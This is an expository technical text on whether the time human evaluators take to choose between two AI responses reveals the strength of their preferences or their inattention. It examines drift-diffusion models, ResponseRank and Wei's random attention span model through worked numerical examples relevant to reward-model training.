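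RewardBench 2 tests whether reward models generalise to new kinds of data. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model scored 52.6%, while ResponseRank scored 47.2% with recorded times and 47.7% with random rankings. On held-out MultiPref pairs, the Bradley–Terry model scored 70.9%, while ResponseRank scored 72.4% with recorded times and 72.2% with random rankings, so the times contributed almost nothing to the improvement. The ranking loss may have reduced overfitting, since training the Bradley–Terry model for two passes through the data instead of three raised its score to 74.2%.

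Other signals of preference strength worked better than response times. ResponseRank scored 53.2% on RewardBench 2 when it used evaluators' statements of whether their preference was slight or clear, although this was not a statistically significant gain over Bradley–Terry. It scored 55.6% when it used agreement among the four evaluators. Agreement is much more expensive to collect than response times because several people must judge the same pair.

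Correlations in the dataset help explain the result. Within each evaluator's comparisons, response time had a median correlation of +0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with agreement, so quick choices were very slightly more likely to be ones on which others agreed. Among texts of similar length, the correlation with agreement weakened to −0.05.

MultiPref is a difficult test for response times because the recorded times include the time evaluators spent rating the responses on several criteria and justifying their choices. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that times might be more informative when people only have to choose. Their result does not rule this out, but none of the successful tests of the four methods used times from people comparing AI responses.

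### Response length

If a developer doesn't subtract reading time from response time, preferences look weaker than they are, especially when the text is long. With a drift of 3 and a bound of 1, the ratio of mean choice to mean response time is 0.995/0.432 = 2.3 for a short pair that takes 0.1 time units to read, and 0.995/1.332 = 0.75 for a long pair that takes 1 unit. The same preference therefore appears about three times as strong in the short pair.

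Sawarni and colleagues treat reading time as a known constant, although they note that it may depend on the text. They state that misjudging it slightly has only a second-order effect on their robust loss, but a calculation for a single pair contradicts this. Any reading time the developer fails to subtract remains in both the recorded times t and the estimated average T. It cancels from t − T, so the corrective term averages zero and g equals the average signed choice divided by an inflated T. If the unsubtracted reading time is a tenth of the decision time, g falls from 3 to 2.73. The error in g is roughly proportional to the unsubtracted time, as it is with the simple loss.

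The basic, two-part formula of Echenique and colleagues (2026) is even more sensitive to reading time. With 1,000 choices, a true bound of 1 and a reading time of just 0.1, it estimates the bound at about 1.9. They also provide a three-part formula that estimates the bound and the reading time together, but it assumes that reading time is the same for every person and every pair. To account for longer responses, they suggest adding a feature to the drift, but this would push choices towards one of the two responses, whereas a longer reading time delays the choice without favouring either.

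ResponseRank can compare response times within groups of texts of similar length, but this made little difference on MultiPref. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that evaluators may skim or skip parts of longer texts, which would make length a poor guide to reading time.

### Personal speed and caution

Grouping by evaluator also accounts for people who are generally fast or slow, but it requires several comparisons from each person and a record of who made each one. It also discards differences between people in how strong their preferences are, because an evaluator who is nearly indifferent in every comparison still has a quickest one.

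The 2026 method does not require evaluators' identities, but it assumes that they all have the same bound. Echenique and colleagues prove that if bounds vary, their basic formula finds the lowest one. With a bound of 1, a choice that takes 0.5 units of time should have a weight of 1.0. If a few hasty evaluators bring the estimated bound down to 0.5, that weight falls to 0.008, so the more cautious evaluators' choices barely count. Estimating a separate bound for each known group, such as evaluators who used the same interface, partly solves the problem.

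### Interruptions and accidental clicks

Suppose one evaluator in a hundred takes a phone call while deciding, and the call lasts 100 times as long as an average decision. The average time doubles and the ratio halves, so the preference looks half as strong. This affects both the quadratic loss and the robust loss. Sawarni and colleagues cap very long times in one version of their method, mainly because their proofs require a bounded loss. A cap would also limit the effect of interruptions.

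ResponseRank puts a comparison interrupted by a call at the bottom of its group, whether the call lasted five minutes or an hour. The weights in the 2026 method shrink almost to zero for long response times, so the interruption removes about one choice in a hundred and lowers the estimated preference by about 1%.

The same weights make that method vulnerable to accidental clicks. With a bound of 1, a choice made after 0.01 units of time has a weight of 99. One such click among 100 choices would shift the estimated average drift by about 1 and also distort the estimate of the bound.

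### An evaluator who considers only one response

None of the four methods was designed for an evaluator who skips a response. Sawarni and colleagues and both papers by Echenique and colleagues use models in which the choice and its response time result from comparing the two options. ResponseRank assumes that quicker choices within a group reflect stronger preferences, though it does not model the decision process. Kaufmann and colleagues mention skimming only as a possible explanation for their MultiPref results, and their loss does not account for it. All four methods would therefore wrongly treat a quick choice made without reading the alternative as a strong preference.

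## Response time as a measure of how much was considered

A quick choice may come from an evaluator with a clear preference, or from one who read only part of the menu. In the drift-diffusion model, noise or a lack of caution can also make a choice quick, but among equally cautious people, a shorter average time indicates a stronger preference. In Wei's *random attention span model*, a quick choice is instead a sign that the person considered little. If that is right, slower choices are better informed, and comparing how often people pick each option when they choose quickly and when they choose slowly can reveal which options they prefer, even if the menu stays the same. Wei points out that firms find it costly to change their menus often, whereas most online shopping platforms already record how long customers take.

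### Choice frequencies at each response time

Wei sorts the choices from a single menu by the time t that people took. Here π(a|t) is the share who choose option a among people who take time t, and μ(T|t) is the probability that one of these people considers exactly the options in T. Everyone considers at least one option and picks the best of those they consider. If they all share one ranking, the choice equation holds separately at each time:

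π(a|t) = sum of μ(T|t) over every T in which a is the best option.

As before, the equation alone fits any data, so Wei adds two assumptions. One of them, *preference stability*, is that quick and slow people have the same mix of rankings. Without it, choice frequencies could change with response time just because people with different tastes take different amounts of time.

*Time monotonicity* restricts attention. Let α(T|t) be the probability that someone who takes time t considers nothing outside T, which is the sum of μ(R|t) over every R within T. For every T and every later time t′, the assumption is

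α(T|t′) ≤ α(T|t).

The assumption is that slower people are no more likely than quicker ones to have considered only options from any given part of the menu. Wei motivates this with an online shopper who looks at one item, then sees others without forgetting the first. But the data include only what people chose when they stopped, so in practice the assumption is about how people who stopped early differ from other people who stopped late.

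Time monotonicity implies that slower people are at least as likely to consider each option, but the reverse is not true. In Wei's example, half of the quick people consider only a, and the other half consider b and c. Half of the slow people consider a and b, and the other half consider only c. Quick and slow people therefore have the same 50% chance of considering each option. Time monotonicity still fails because the probability of considering only c rises from 0 to 50%, as if people who had looked at b and c had forgotten b.

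The assumption can fail even when slow people are more likely to consider each option. If 90% of the slow people considered all three options and 10% considered only c, the chance of being considered would rise to 90% for a and b and 100% for c. But the probability of considering only c would also rise, from 0 to 10%.

### Search processes that satisfy time monotonicity

One process that satisfies the assumption is independent consideration, with a probability γ of noticing each option that grows over time. The probability of considering nothing outside T is then

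α(T|t) = product of (1 − γ(b)) over every b outside T,

and each factor shrinks as people take longer.

This formula includes evaluators who notice nothing, whom the rest of Wei's model excludes. If evaluators must look again until they notice something, time monotonicity can fail. Suppose a quick look gives an evaluator a 0.5 probability of noticing each of two responses, a and b. Among evaluators who notice at least one, the probability of considering only a is 0.25/0.75, or 33%. If a longer look raises the probability of noticing a to 0.9 but leaves that of b at 0.5, the probability of considering only a rises to 0.45/0.95, or 47%. The problem disappears if everyone always considers one particular option, as Wei assumes about the default in the lottery experiment.

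To model a growing γ, Wei adapts the drift-diffusion model so that the running total measures an option's salience instead of its quality. An option is in the consideration set at time t if its total is above a threshold at that time. With a drift of 0.5, a threshold of 1 and standard noise, the probability that an option is in the set is 31% at t = 1 and 69% at t = 4.

Satisficing search also meets the assumption if people who take longer are harder to please. Suppose evaluators prefer a to b and b to c, and are equally likely to examine the responses in any of the six orders. Quick evaluators accept any response, medium ones accept a or b, and slow ones accept only a.

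| Evaluators | Consideration sets | Choose a | Choose b | Choose c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | {a} 1/3, {b} 1/3, {c} 1/3 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Medium | {a} 1/3, {b} 1/3, {a, c} 1/6, {b, c} 1/6 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Slow | {a} 1/3, {a, b} 1/6, {a, c} 1/6, {a, b, c} 1/3 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

For instance, the probability of considering nothing outside {b, c} falls from 2/3 to 1/2 and then to zero. The corresponding probability for any other part of the menu never rises either.

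The result depends on why some people take longer. In the earlier satisficing example with unequal search orders, everyone had the same standards, and both a and b were good enough. Suppose time reflects the number of options examined. Among people who stop after one option, 40% choose a and 60% choose b. Among those who stop after two, 33% choose a and 67% choose b, because people who start with c look at b next more often than a. The probability of considering nothing outside {b, c} therefore rises from 60% to 67%, which violates time monotonicity. A researcher who assumed time monotonicity would conclude that b is better than a, although nobody considered both.

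*Markov Stochastic Choice* (2024) presents a model in which attention moves from option to option and time pressure makes people more likely to stop. It shows that changing where people look first can sway their choices, especially when time is short.

### What follows if everyone shares one ranking

Wei's central result is that, under a shared ranking, the total share of the k worst options cannot rise with time, for any k. Let L be the set of the k worst options. People choose the best option they consider, so they choose from L exactly when they consider nothing outside it. The total share of the options in L is therefore α(L|t), the probability of considering nothing outside L, which cannot rise with time because of time monotonicity.

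When k = 1, this means that the worst option can never gain share over time, and when k is one less than the number of options, the best option can never lose share. An option in between can gain share and also lose it. In the table, b rises from 33% to 50% before falling to zero, but the combined share of b and c falls from 67% to 50% to zero.

Wei also proves the converse, that any ranking that meets this condition at every time fits the data. Wei assumes that people who choose an option considered exactly that option and everything worse, so each choice is the best option considered, as the model requires. Each of these consideration sets contains all the smaller ones. For any part T of the menu, α(T|t) is therefore the total share of some number of the worst options (or zero, if T leaves out the very worst). The condition ensures that this total never rises, so time monotonicity holds.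 Choices and times from a single menu therefore cannot eliminate any ranking that passes the test, unless the researcher assumes more about attention.

*Growing attention* (Masatlioglu and Vu, 2024) presents a separate model based on nested consideration sets, which expand from less attentive to more attentive people rather than over time. This gives a stronger result than Wei's, because the data uniquely determine which consideration sets people have and how common each one is. If slower people were also more attentive in this sense, time monotonicity would hold, because fewer of them would have consideration sets small enough to fit inside any given part of the menu.

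### Eliminating rankings

The result gives Wei an algorithm for rejecting rankings:

1. Propose an option as the best. If the total share of all the others ever rises, reject every ranking that starts with this option.
2. For each option that remains, propose a second-best. If the total share of the options below these two ever rises, reject every ranking that starts with this pair.
3. Continue down the ranking in the same way.

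With six options there are 720 possible rankings, and rejecting one option as the best eliminates 120 of them at once.

In the satisficing table, b's share falls from 50% to zero and c's falls from 33% to zero, so neither can be the best, and a must be. If b were the worst, its share could not have risen from 33% to 50%, so c must be the worst. The algorithm recovers the ranking a, b, c from choice frequencies and times alone.

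Three time groups were necessary for this. Two cannot contradict the model, whatever people choose, because one ranking always passes every check: the one that orders the options by how much their shares changed, with the largest gain first. The changes add up to zero, so the k smallest cannot have a positive total. With three options, two time groups also cannot settle the whole ranking. If one option gains and the other two lose, the two that lose could be in either order, and if two gain and one loses, the two that gain could be in either order.

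### An option that nobody chooses

Wei illustrates the algorithm with three options that everyone ranks a, b, c. Quick people consider only b and c, so they all choose b. Slow people consider everything and choose a. A researcher sees only that the choice changes from b to a. These are the checks for all six rankings:

| Ranking, best to worst | Share of the worst option, quick to slow | Share of the two worst, quick to slow | Result |
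|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0% to 0% | 100% to 0% | Survives |
| a, c, b | 100% to 0% | 100% to 0% | Survives |
| b, a, c | 0% to 0% | 0% to 100% | Rejected |
| b, c, a | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% | Rejected |
| c, a, b | 100% to 0% | 100% to 100% | Survives |
| c, b, a | 0% to 100% | 100% to 100% | Rejected |

The three surviving rankings agree only that a is better than b. Wei also rules out c as the best or second-best option because nobody chose it, which leaves the ranking a, b, c. But this does not follow from the model, since c may have gone unchosen because nobody considered it. Suppose everyone ranks the options c, a, b, but quick people consider only b and slow people consider only a and b. Quick people then choose b and slow people choose a, which matches the data and satisfies time monotonicity.

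Assuming that at least a few people consider c at some point could justify part of Wei's conclusion. If c were the best option, those people would have chosen it. But c could still be second-best, because quick people might consider only b, and slow people might consider all three and choose a. To place c below b, a researcher would need to know that some of the quick people also considered c and still chose b.

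A reward model fitted to these choices would give c the lowest score. That would be right if evaluators had read c and rejected it, but the data would look the same if c were the best response and no one had opened it.

### When people rank the options differently

If people have different rankings, the choice frequencies at each time are an average over those rankings. Wei allows attention to depend on a person's ranking as well as on time, which is realistic for satisficing, since people who like an option stop when they reach it. Time monotonicity then has to hold separately among people with each ranking. In matrix form, the model is

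U · M · P = Π.

The matrix U contains the attention probabilities, with a row for each time group and a column for each combination of ranking and consideration set. M uses zeros and ones to record which option a person with a given ranking picks from a given set. P contains the share of people with each ranking, and Π contains the choice frequencies. The researcher knows M and can estimate Π from the data, but has to infer U and P.

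Different combinations of attention and preferences can produce the same choices. In the satisficing table, up to a third of evaluators could rank a last. These evaluators choose a only if they consider nothing else. Since all slow evaluators choose a, the slow ones with this ranking must consider only a. By time monotonicity, the quick and medium ones with this ranking must also consider only a, and therefore choose it. By preference stability, evaluators with this ranking make up the same fraction of every time group. Only a third of quick evaluators choose a, so at most a third of all evaluators can rank it last.

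Any fraction from zero to a third fits the data if the remaining evaluators rank the options a, b, c. The same table gave a complete ranking under the assumption that everyone had the same preferences. Much of the earlier result therefore came from that assumption.

With three options and three time groups, there are six rankings and seven possible consideration sets, so U has 6 × 7 × 3 = 126 entries, but the data provide only six independent choice frequencies. Larger menus make the problem worse. Wei notes that the mix of preferences would be unique if U were known, the rankings implied sufficiently different choices, and there were more than (n − 1)! time groups for n options. For six options, that means more than 120 groups. An unrestricted mix of 720 rankings needs at least 144, because it has 719 independent proportions and each group provides only five independent frequencies.

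Wei therefore estimates U and P by simulation. For each ranking, a *hit-and-run algorithm* starts with the attention probabilities of the quickest group and moves them a random distance in a random direction, keeping only directions in which no α(T|t) rises. The result becomes the starting point for the next group. Wei generates many attention rules this way, finds the preference shares that best fit the choices under each rule, and keeps the rule with the smallest error.

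To test the method, Wei simulated choices from three options in three time groups, with all six rankings equally common. Wei counted the method as successful if at least one simulated rule came within a distance of 0.05 of the true choice frequencies. This happened 45% of the time with 10 simulated rules, 80% with 100, 90% with 1,000 and 99% with 10,000. The test shows that the method can find an attention rule that reproduces the choices, but not that the rule or the preference shares are correct, because other combinations may do so equally well.

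### The model applied to lottery choices

Wei applied the method to the lottery experiment of Aguiar and colleagues, using only people who chose from the full menu of five lotteries and the default. The paper reports 171 such choices. Wei put those made in zero seconds into the first time group and used a clustering algorithm to divide the rest into five more.

| Time group | Lottery 1 | Lottery 2 | Lottery 3 | Lottery 4 | Lottery 5 | Default |
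|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (quickest) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 14% | 20% | 14% | 17% | 11% | 22% |
| 3 | 15% | 33% | 20% | 13% | 10% | 8% |
| 4 | 14% | 46% | 12% | 5% | 11% | 11% |
| 5 | 21% | 40% | 11% | 2% | 21% | 5% |
| 6 (slowest) | 14% | 31% | 17% | 11% | 17% | 10% |

Everyone in the quickest group took the default, which was already selected on the screen. Wei concludes that people at first considered only the default, which fits with its share falling to 22% in the second group. Some of the quickest people may also have clicked through without making a choice.

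Taken at face value, the table rules out a single shared ranking. The best option can never lose share, but every option in the table loses share at least once. Some of these drops are tiny, though, and the groups are small. If 171 choices were spread evenly over six groups, each would have about 28, and a share of 20% would have a standard error of 7 or 8 percentage points. (The exact group sizes are unclear. At full precision, the shares in groups 2 to 6 are multiples of 1/98, 1/96 or 1/100, which would literally require at least 490 choices. Wei may instead have rounded the percentages and rescaled them to add up to 100%.)

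To estimate how preferences differ, Wei assumed that each person's attitude to risk follows a standard formula with one parameter, σ, which is higher for more cautious people. With σ between −1 and 1 and the default ranked last, only six rankings of the lotteries are possible. The following table compares Wei's estimates with those from a logit attention model, which uses how people's choices change from one menu to another.

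| Ranking of the lotteries, best to worst | Range of σ | Estimate from response times | Same, without assuming the default is last | Estimate from menu variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 3, 5, 2 | −1 to 0.229 | 30.2% | 25.7% | 30.5% |
| 4, 1, 5, 3, 2 | 0.229 to 0.261 | 0% | 0% | 4.9% |
| 4, 5, 1, 3, 2 | 0.261 to 0.273 | 0% | 0% | 4.9% |
| 5, 4, 2, 3, 1 | 0.273 to 0.283 | 23.0% | 32.3% | 4.9% |
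| 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 | 0.283 to 0.300 | 0% | 0% | 4.9% |
| 2, 5, 3, 4, 1 | 0.300 to 1 | 46.8% | 41.9% | 49.9% |

The two methods nearly agree on the most common rankings, those that start with lottery 1 or lottery 2. Overall, about 18% of people would have to change rankings to turn one set of estimates into the other. The agreement is encouraging because the methods use different information, although both rely on the same experiment and the same six rankings. The experiment provides no independent measure of preferences, whereas in the travel-choice experiment Cattaneo and colleagues could compare their estimates with participants' own rankings.

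The estimates differ most for lottery 5, which 23% of people like best according to Wei's estimates and 10% according to those from menu variation. It has five possible prizes, more than any other lottery, and Wei suggests that people avoid considering it because it looks complicated, although they might prefer it if they did. The model is designed to find hidden preferences like this, and the lottery's share was indeed higher in the two slowest groups.

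But the estimate also implies that 23% of people have a value of σ between 0.273 and 0.283, while nobody has a value in the slightly wider ranges on either side. This concentration is hard to believe, and may instead come from the small sample or from choosing one attention rule among the many that fit the data.

The main estimate assumes that everyone ranks the default last. If so, the default's share of choices cannot rise with time, even when people disagree about the lotteries. In the data it rises from 8% to 11% and later from 5% to 10%, though both increases are small enough to be sampling error. Wei considers the estimates robust, but dropping the assumption changed them by up to nine percentage points.

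Wei then tested whether the model could have produced the data and did not reject it (*p* = 0.245). The test covered only the simulated attention rule that fitted best, so a rejection would have ruled out that rule but not the model, since another rule might have worked. Wei says that the model probably generated the data, but a test with so few choices could easily miss a serious violation. Wei also selected the rule to fit the same choices and kept it fixed when calculating the *p*-value, which makes a rejection less likely.

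A job-market version of the paper, summarised in Wei's *Thesis Abstract*, reports the same test result and the same general agreement with the estimates from menu variation.

### When slower people have not considered more

Both of Wei's assumptions are less secure when people compare long texts. PreferRead showed that evaluators can read more slowly without covering more of the text, so extra time can reflect a slower pace or a harder comparison instead of wider reading. Forgetting was a likely cause of many mistakes in the snack experiment, and evaluators who take a long time may also forget a response before they choose, which leaves them with a smaller consideration set.

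Preference stability can fail because people tend to take longer when they are nearly indifferent. Suppose everyone reads all the responses, half of them strongly prefer a, and the other half slightly prefer b. If 80% of those who prefer a choose quickly but only 20% of those who prefer b do, then evaluators pick a in 80% of quick choices and 20% of slow ones. A researcher who assumed a shared ranking and time monotonicity would wrongly conclude that everyone prefers b and that quick evaluators had overlooked it.

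Wei also sketches a model that combines the two explanations of response time, in which evidence about an option accumulates only once the person considers it. Suppose that a and b generate evidence at rates of 3 and 2, and that during the first unit of time 80% of people consider only b while the rest consider both. The average net evidence for a is then 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × (3 − 2) = −1.4, which favours the worse option. If everyone considers both from then on, the average rises by 1 per unit of time and stays negative until t = 2.4. Anyone who needs little evidence may have chosen b by then. Wei concludes that the combined model gives the right preference if people take long enough, but that at intermediate times it can neither predict choices nor identify preferences.

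## Whether response times can correct for inattention

In the drift-diffusion model, a quick choice suggests a strong preference, while in Wei's random attention span model it suggests that the evaluator may have overlooked a response. For pairs, the models therefore differ on whether slower evaluators choose the better response more often than quicker ones.

### Do slower evaluators choose better?

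In Wei's model, if all evaluators prefer A to B, the share who choose A never falls as response time increases. For example, if 40% of quick evaluators overlook A but only 10% of slow ones do, the share rises from 60% to 90%.

In the drift-diffusion model, the answer depends on the bound. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, let the bound change over time and prove that

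odds of choosing the better response at time t = exp(2·v·b(t)),

where v is the drift towards that response and b(t) is the bound at time t. Every path of the running total that ends at the upper bound has a mirror image that ends at the lower bound at the same moment, and the drift makes the first path exp(2·v·b(t)) times as likely as the second. With a drift of 0.5 and a fixed bound of 1, evaluators choose the better response 73% of the time, however long they take. If the bound falls from 1 to 0.5, this share falls to 62%.

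A falling bound can be sensible when an evaluator does not know how much two responses differ in value. If the evidence is still balanced after a long time, that suggests the responses are nearly equal, so more reading is not worth the effort. Fudenberg and colleagues show that this evaluator's best bound eventually falls towards zero, roughly in proportion to 1/t. An evaluator who knows the size of the difference, but not which response is better, should keep a fixed bound. They should treat balanced evidence as bad luck and continue as if they had just started.

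Even with a fixed bound, accuracy falls with time if some pairs are easier than others. Suppose the bound is 1 and the drift varies between pairs, following a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. When an evaluator chooses A at time t, the running total is 1, and Bayes' rule gives the drift a normal distribution with a mean and a variance of 1/(1 + t). The choice is correct if the drift is positive, which has probability

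Φ(1/√(1 + t)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 82% at t = 0.2, 76% at t = 1 and 69% at t = 3. Quick choices are more accurate because more of them come from easy pairs.

More time gives evaluators more information. If a clock stopped every evaluator at a set moment, those with a drift of 0.5 would be right 69% of the time at t = 1 and 84% at t = 4. But people who decide for themselves when to stop tend to stop early when the evidence is strong. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that this selection keeps accuracy, averaged over many pairs, from rising with response time if people stop optimally, face a constant penalty per unit of time, and have accurate expectations about how much the options differ.

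Accuracy can rise with response time if evaluators differ in caution. With a drift of 0.5, hasty evaluators with a bound of 0.5 are right 62% of the time, and cautious ones with a bound of 2 are right 88% of the time. The quickest choices come almost entirely from the hasty group and the slowest from the cautious group.

| What differs between quick and slow choices | Better response's share, quick | Better response's share, slow |
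|---|---|---|
| Slow evaluators overlook it less often | 60% | 90% |
| Nothing (fixed bound and drift) | 73% | 73% |
| The bound has fallen from 1 to 0.5 | 73% | 62% |
| Slow choices come from harder pairs | 82% | 69% |
| Slow choices come from more cautious evaluators | 62% | 88% |

We therefore cannot prove inattention from a rise or rule it out from a fall. Fudenberg and colleagues also prove that any pattern of rising or falling bounds is optimal for some way the cost of time could change. An earlier version of their paper, *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015), suggests that people under time pressure may stop at random, which would make their later choices more accurate. Evaluators who earn a fixed amount per comparison may feel similar pressure.

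The best data come from an experiment in which 39 hungry people rated 70 foods and then each made 100 choices between two snacks. A choice counted as correct if the person picked the food they had rated higher. Fudenberg and colleagues fitted a bound that could fall over time, and it fell significantly for all but three people. The response times give weaker support. Twelve people were significantly quicker when they chose correctly, and the other 27 showed no significant difference in speed, possibly because they made few errors. In a later experiment that Fudenberg and colleagues describe, people judged which way most of a set of dots was moving, and their quicker choices were again more accurate. Both tasks are easy to take in at a glance, so the results are weak evidence about evaluators who might leave a page of text unread.

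### Opposite conclusions from the same choices

Suppose 75% of quick evaluators and 60% of slow ones choose A over B. If all evaluators rank A and B the same way and time monotonicity holds, the better response's share cannot fall as evaluators take longer. A's share falls, so B must be better. If quick choices instead reflect strong preferences, A must be better, because it leads in both groups and by more among quick evaluators.

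The table applies both interpretations to four patterns, assuming that the quick and slow groups are the same size and that A's share is constant within each group. The last column uses the condition of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, under which a response is better on average if, at every cutoff time, it has been chosen more often than the other.

| A's share, quick | A's share, slow | A's share overall | Better response if time reflects attention | Better response if time reflects strength |
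|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 60% | 67.5% | B | A |
| 60% | 75% | 67.5% | A | A |
| 40% | 60% | 50% | A | B |
| 40% | 70% | 55% | A | No answer |

A reward model fitted to the choices alone would learn the same gap of 0.73 in favour of A from each of the first two rows. A is better under both interpretations of the second row, but the evaluators who chose B may have overlooked A, or may have considered both responses and preferred B at that moment.

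Knowing roughly how much neglect is plausible can help settle the conflict. If everyone prefers B in the first row, then everyone who chose A overlooked B, including the 60% of slow evaluators who chose A. In PreferRead, people probably ignored the rejected response completely in less than 16% of trials. If neglect is similarly rare in these comparisons, evaluators cannot all prefer B. They may still disagree with one another, which neither interpretation allows for in its simplest form.

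### How response times can magnify the bias

Suppose responses A and B are equally good, but A is more salient. After 0.2 units of time, 30% of evaluators choose A without reading B. The other 70% read both and follow the drift-diffusion model with a bound of 1 and a drift of 0, so they split evenly and take 1 unit of time on average.

A's share is 0.30 + 0.35 = 65%. A developer who uses only the choices would estimate the drift as

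½ ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.31.

The average signed choice is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. The average time is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.76. A developer who also uses the times would therefore estimate

0.30/0.76 = 0.39.

The correct answer is zero, so adding response times increases the error by more than a quarter. The robust loss of Sawarni and colleagues estimates the same ratio, so it gives the same wrong answer.

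The error grows because the evaluators who skip B are quick. If everyone had a drift of 0.31, the average time would be tanh(0.31)/0.31 = 0.97. The observed average is 0.76, and under the drift-diffusion model a shorter time implies a stronger preference. Using response times would reduce the error only if the evaluators who skipped B took longer than 0.90 on average, since 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 = 0.97, and that is almost as long as the evaluators who read both responses take.

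The method that Echenique and colleagues designed for evaluators with different preferences does much worse, because it gives quick choices more weight. With a bound of 1, a choice made at 0.2 has a weight of 4. The evaluators who read both responses contribute zero on average, so the estimate is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. If the developer also has to estimate the bound, the error increases again. With the setting the method uses for 1,000 choices (λ = 18) and no sampling error, the estimated bound is

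[ln(0.01167) − ln(0.00000877)]/6 = 1.2,

where the two numbers in the brackets are the averages of exp(−18t) and exp(−72t). The weight of a choice at 0.2 then rises to about 5.2 and the estimate to about 1.5.

These weights can also reverse a correct ranking. Suppose evaluators who read both responses slightly prefer B, with a drift of −0.5. A then wins 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.269 = 49% of comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model and the ratio of average signed choice to average time both still rank B first. With the true bound, the weighted estimate is 1.2 − 0.7 × 0.5 = +0.85, which ranks A first.

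Dropping assumptions about noise does not help. In the original example, equal shares of evaluators have chosen A and B at any time before 0.2, and from then on A's share is 30 percentage points higher. The data therefore pass the test of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, and passing implies that evaluators prefer A on average. ResponseRank, the method of Kaufmann and colleagues, would rank the preferences of the 30% who skipped B among the strongest, since only about 5% of those who read both responses finish within 0.2.

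A strong preference can look almost exactly like skipping. Suppose 30% of evaluators read both responses and strongly prefer A, with a drift of 5, while the rest are indifferent. The 30% would choose A 99.995% of the time, with an average response time of 0.2. A's share would again be 65% and the overall average time 0.76, but the true average drift would be 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 instead of zero. To tell the two populations apart, the developer would need the exact distribution of times and would have to know how long skipping takes.

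Discarding quick choices does not solve this. In the original example, removing every choice made within 0.2 would correctly leave an even split. But the same rule would remove 74% of the choices in a pair with a drift of 6, so a developer would lose most of the evidence on pairs where one response is clearly better.

### What timing reveals when evaluators disagree

Wei's model lets attention depend on taste, but for pairs we can still work out exactly what it implies about how many evaluators prefer A.

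Let p be the share who prefer A, which Wei assumes is the same among quick and slow evaluators. Let x(t) be the probability that someone who prefers A considers only B, and y(t) the probability that someone who prefers B considers only A. Then

π(A|t) = p·[1 − x(t)] + (1 − p)·y(t).

Time monotonicity means that x(t) and y(t) never rise. The first term, which counts people who choose A because they prefer it, can therefore only rise, and it can never exceed p. The second term, which counts people who choose A because they overlooked B, can only fall, and it starts no higher than 1 − p. Every rise in A's share must come from the first term and every fall from the second, so

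total rise in A's share ≤ p ≤ 1 − total fall in A's share.

Suppose the shares in three time groups are 50%, 58% and 62%. The total rise is 12 percentage points and the total fall is zero, so between 12% and 100% of evaluators prefer A. Both extremes fit the data:

| Share who prefer A | What the other evaluators prefer | Who overlooks a response |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | – | 50%, 42% and 38% of evaluators consider only B |
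| 12% | B | 50% of all evaluators prefer B but consider only A, at every speed |

In the second case, none of the evaluators who prefer A notice it in the quickest group, two-thirds do in the middle group, and all do in the slowest. Collecting many more choices would not narrow the range. In the example where A's share falls from 75% to 60%, the bounds on the share of evaluators who prefer A are 0% and 85%. At least 15% must therefore prefer B, but the data do not establish that everyone does.

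Sampling error also makes the bounds unreliable when there are many time groups, so a few large groups are safer. Suppose A's true share is always 55%, and a developer divides 1,000 choices into ten groups of 100. Each share has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so chance alone produces an average rise of 2.8 points from one group to the next (counting falls as zero). Over nine steps, these spurious rises add up to 25 points, and spurious falls add up to about the same. The developer would conclude that between 25% and 75% of evaluators prefer A, even though the true shares imply no bounds.

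If the slowest evaluators consider both responses, they choose the one they prefer, so A's share in the slowest group equals p. With shares of 50%, 58% and 62%, exactly 62% of evaluators prefer A, which gives a reward gap of ln(0.62/0.38) = 0.49. In the salience example, the slow evaluators split evenly, so the gap is zero, which is correct. In the example where A's share falls from 75% to 60%, a majority does prefer A.

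Response times can still bound p, the share of evaluators who prefer A, when some of the slowest evaluators overlook an option. Suppose at most a fraction q of them consider only A, and at most q consider only B. Each kind of neglect can shift A's share by no more than q, so p is within q of the slowest group's share, 62%. With q = 5%, p is between 57% and 67%. With q = 20%, it is between 42% and 82%, so we can't tell whether a majority prefers A. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on q, which the developer has to justify with evidence about how evaluators read the options.

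### Who the slow evaluators are

Using the slowest choices in this way relies on preference stability, which fails badly if evaluators with strong preferences decide quickly. In the drift-diffusion model with a fixed bound, the likelihood of stopping at time t is proportional to

cosh(b·v)·exp(−v²·t/2),

where cosh(x) = (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/2. Suppose the bound is 1, 60% of evaluators strongly prefer A (with a drift of 3), and 40% slightly prefer B (with a drift of −0.5). Those who prefer A make up 85% of the people who stop at t = 0.2 but only 0.2% of those who stop at t = 2. A's share of the choices falls from 89% to 27%. Wei's assumptions would imply that at most 38% of evaluators prefer A, and adding complete attention among the slowest would reduce this to 27%, when the true figure is 60%.

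Hard comparisons cause a similar problem when a developer pools them with easier ones. Suppose A always comes from the newer of two models, and half the pairs are clear and half are close. A wins 90% of quick choices and 95% of slow ones in clear pairs, and 55% and 60% in close pairs. Its share rises with time in both kinds of pair, as it would if slower evaluators overlooked A less often. But if evaluators make 80% of their choices quickly in clear pairs and only 20% in close pairs, A's share falls with time in the pooled data, from 83% of quick choices to 67% of slow ones.

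Difficulty also seems to affect the timing of longer and more complex decisions. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) found that chess players took longer over harder moves, and when it was less certain in advance which move was best. Similarly, evaluators in PreferRead read text more slowly when they disagreed. But *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* (2024) warns that response time alone may not be a reliable measure of difficulty, so a developer cannot simply assume that slow pairs are hard and adjust for difficulty.

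The length of the responses also matters. At 240 words a minute, reading two 100-word responses takes 50 seconds and reading two 400-word responses takes 200. If a developer calls any choice that takes more than a minute slow, the quick group will include people who read both short responses in full, and the slow group will include people who gave up on the long ones after 100 seconds, having read only half the text. Dividing the time by the number of words would help in this example, but an evaluator who stops early because of an obvious error would look inattentive.

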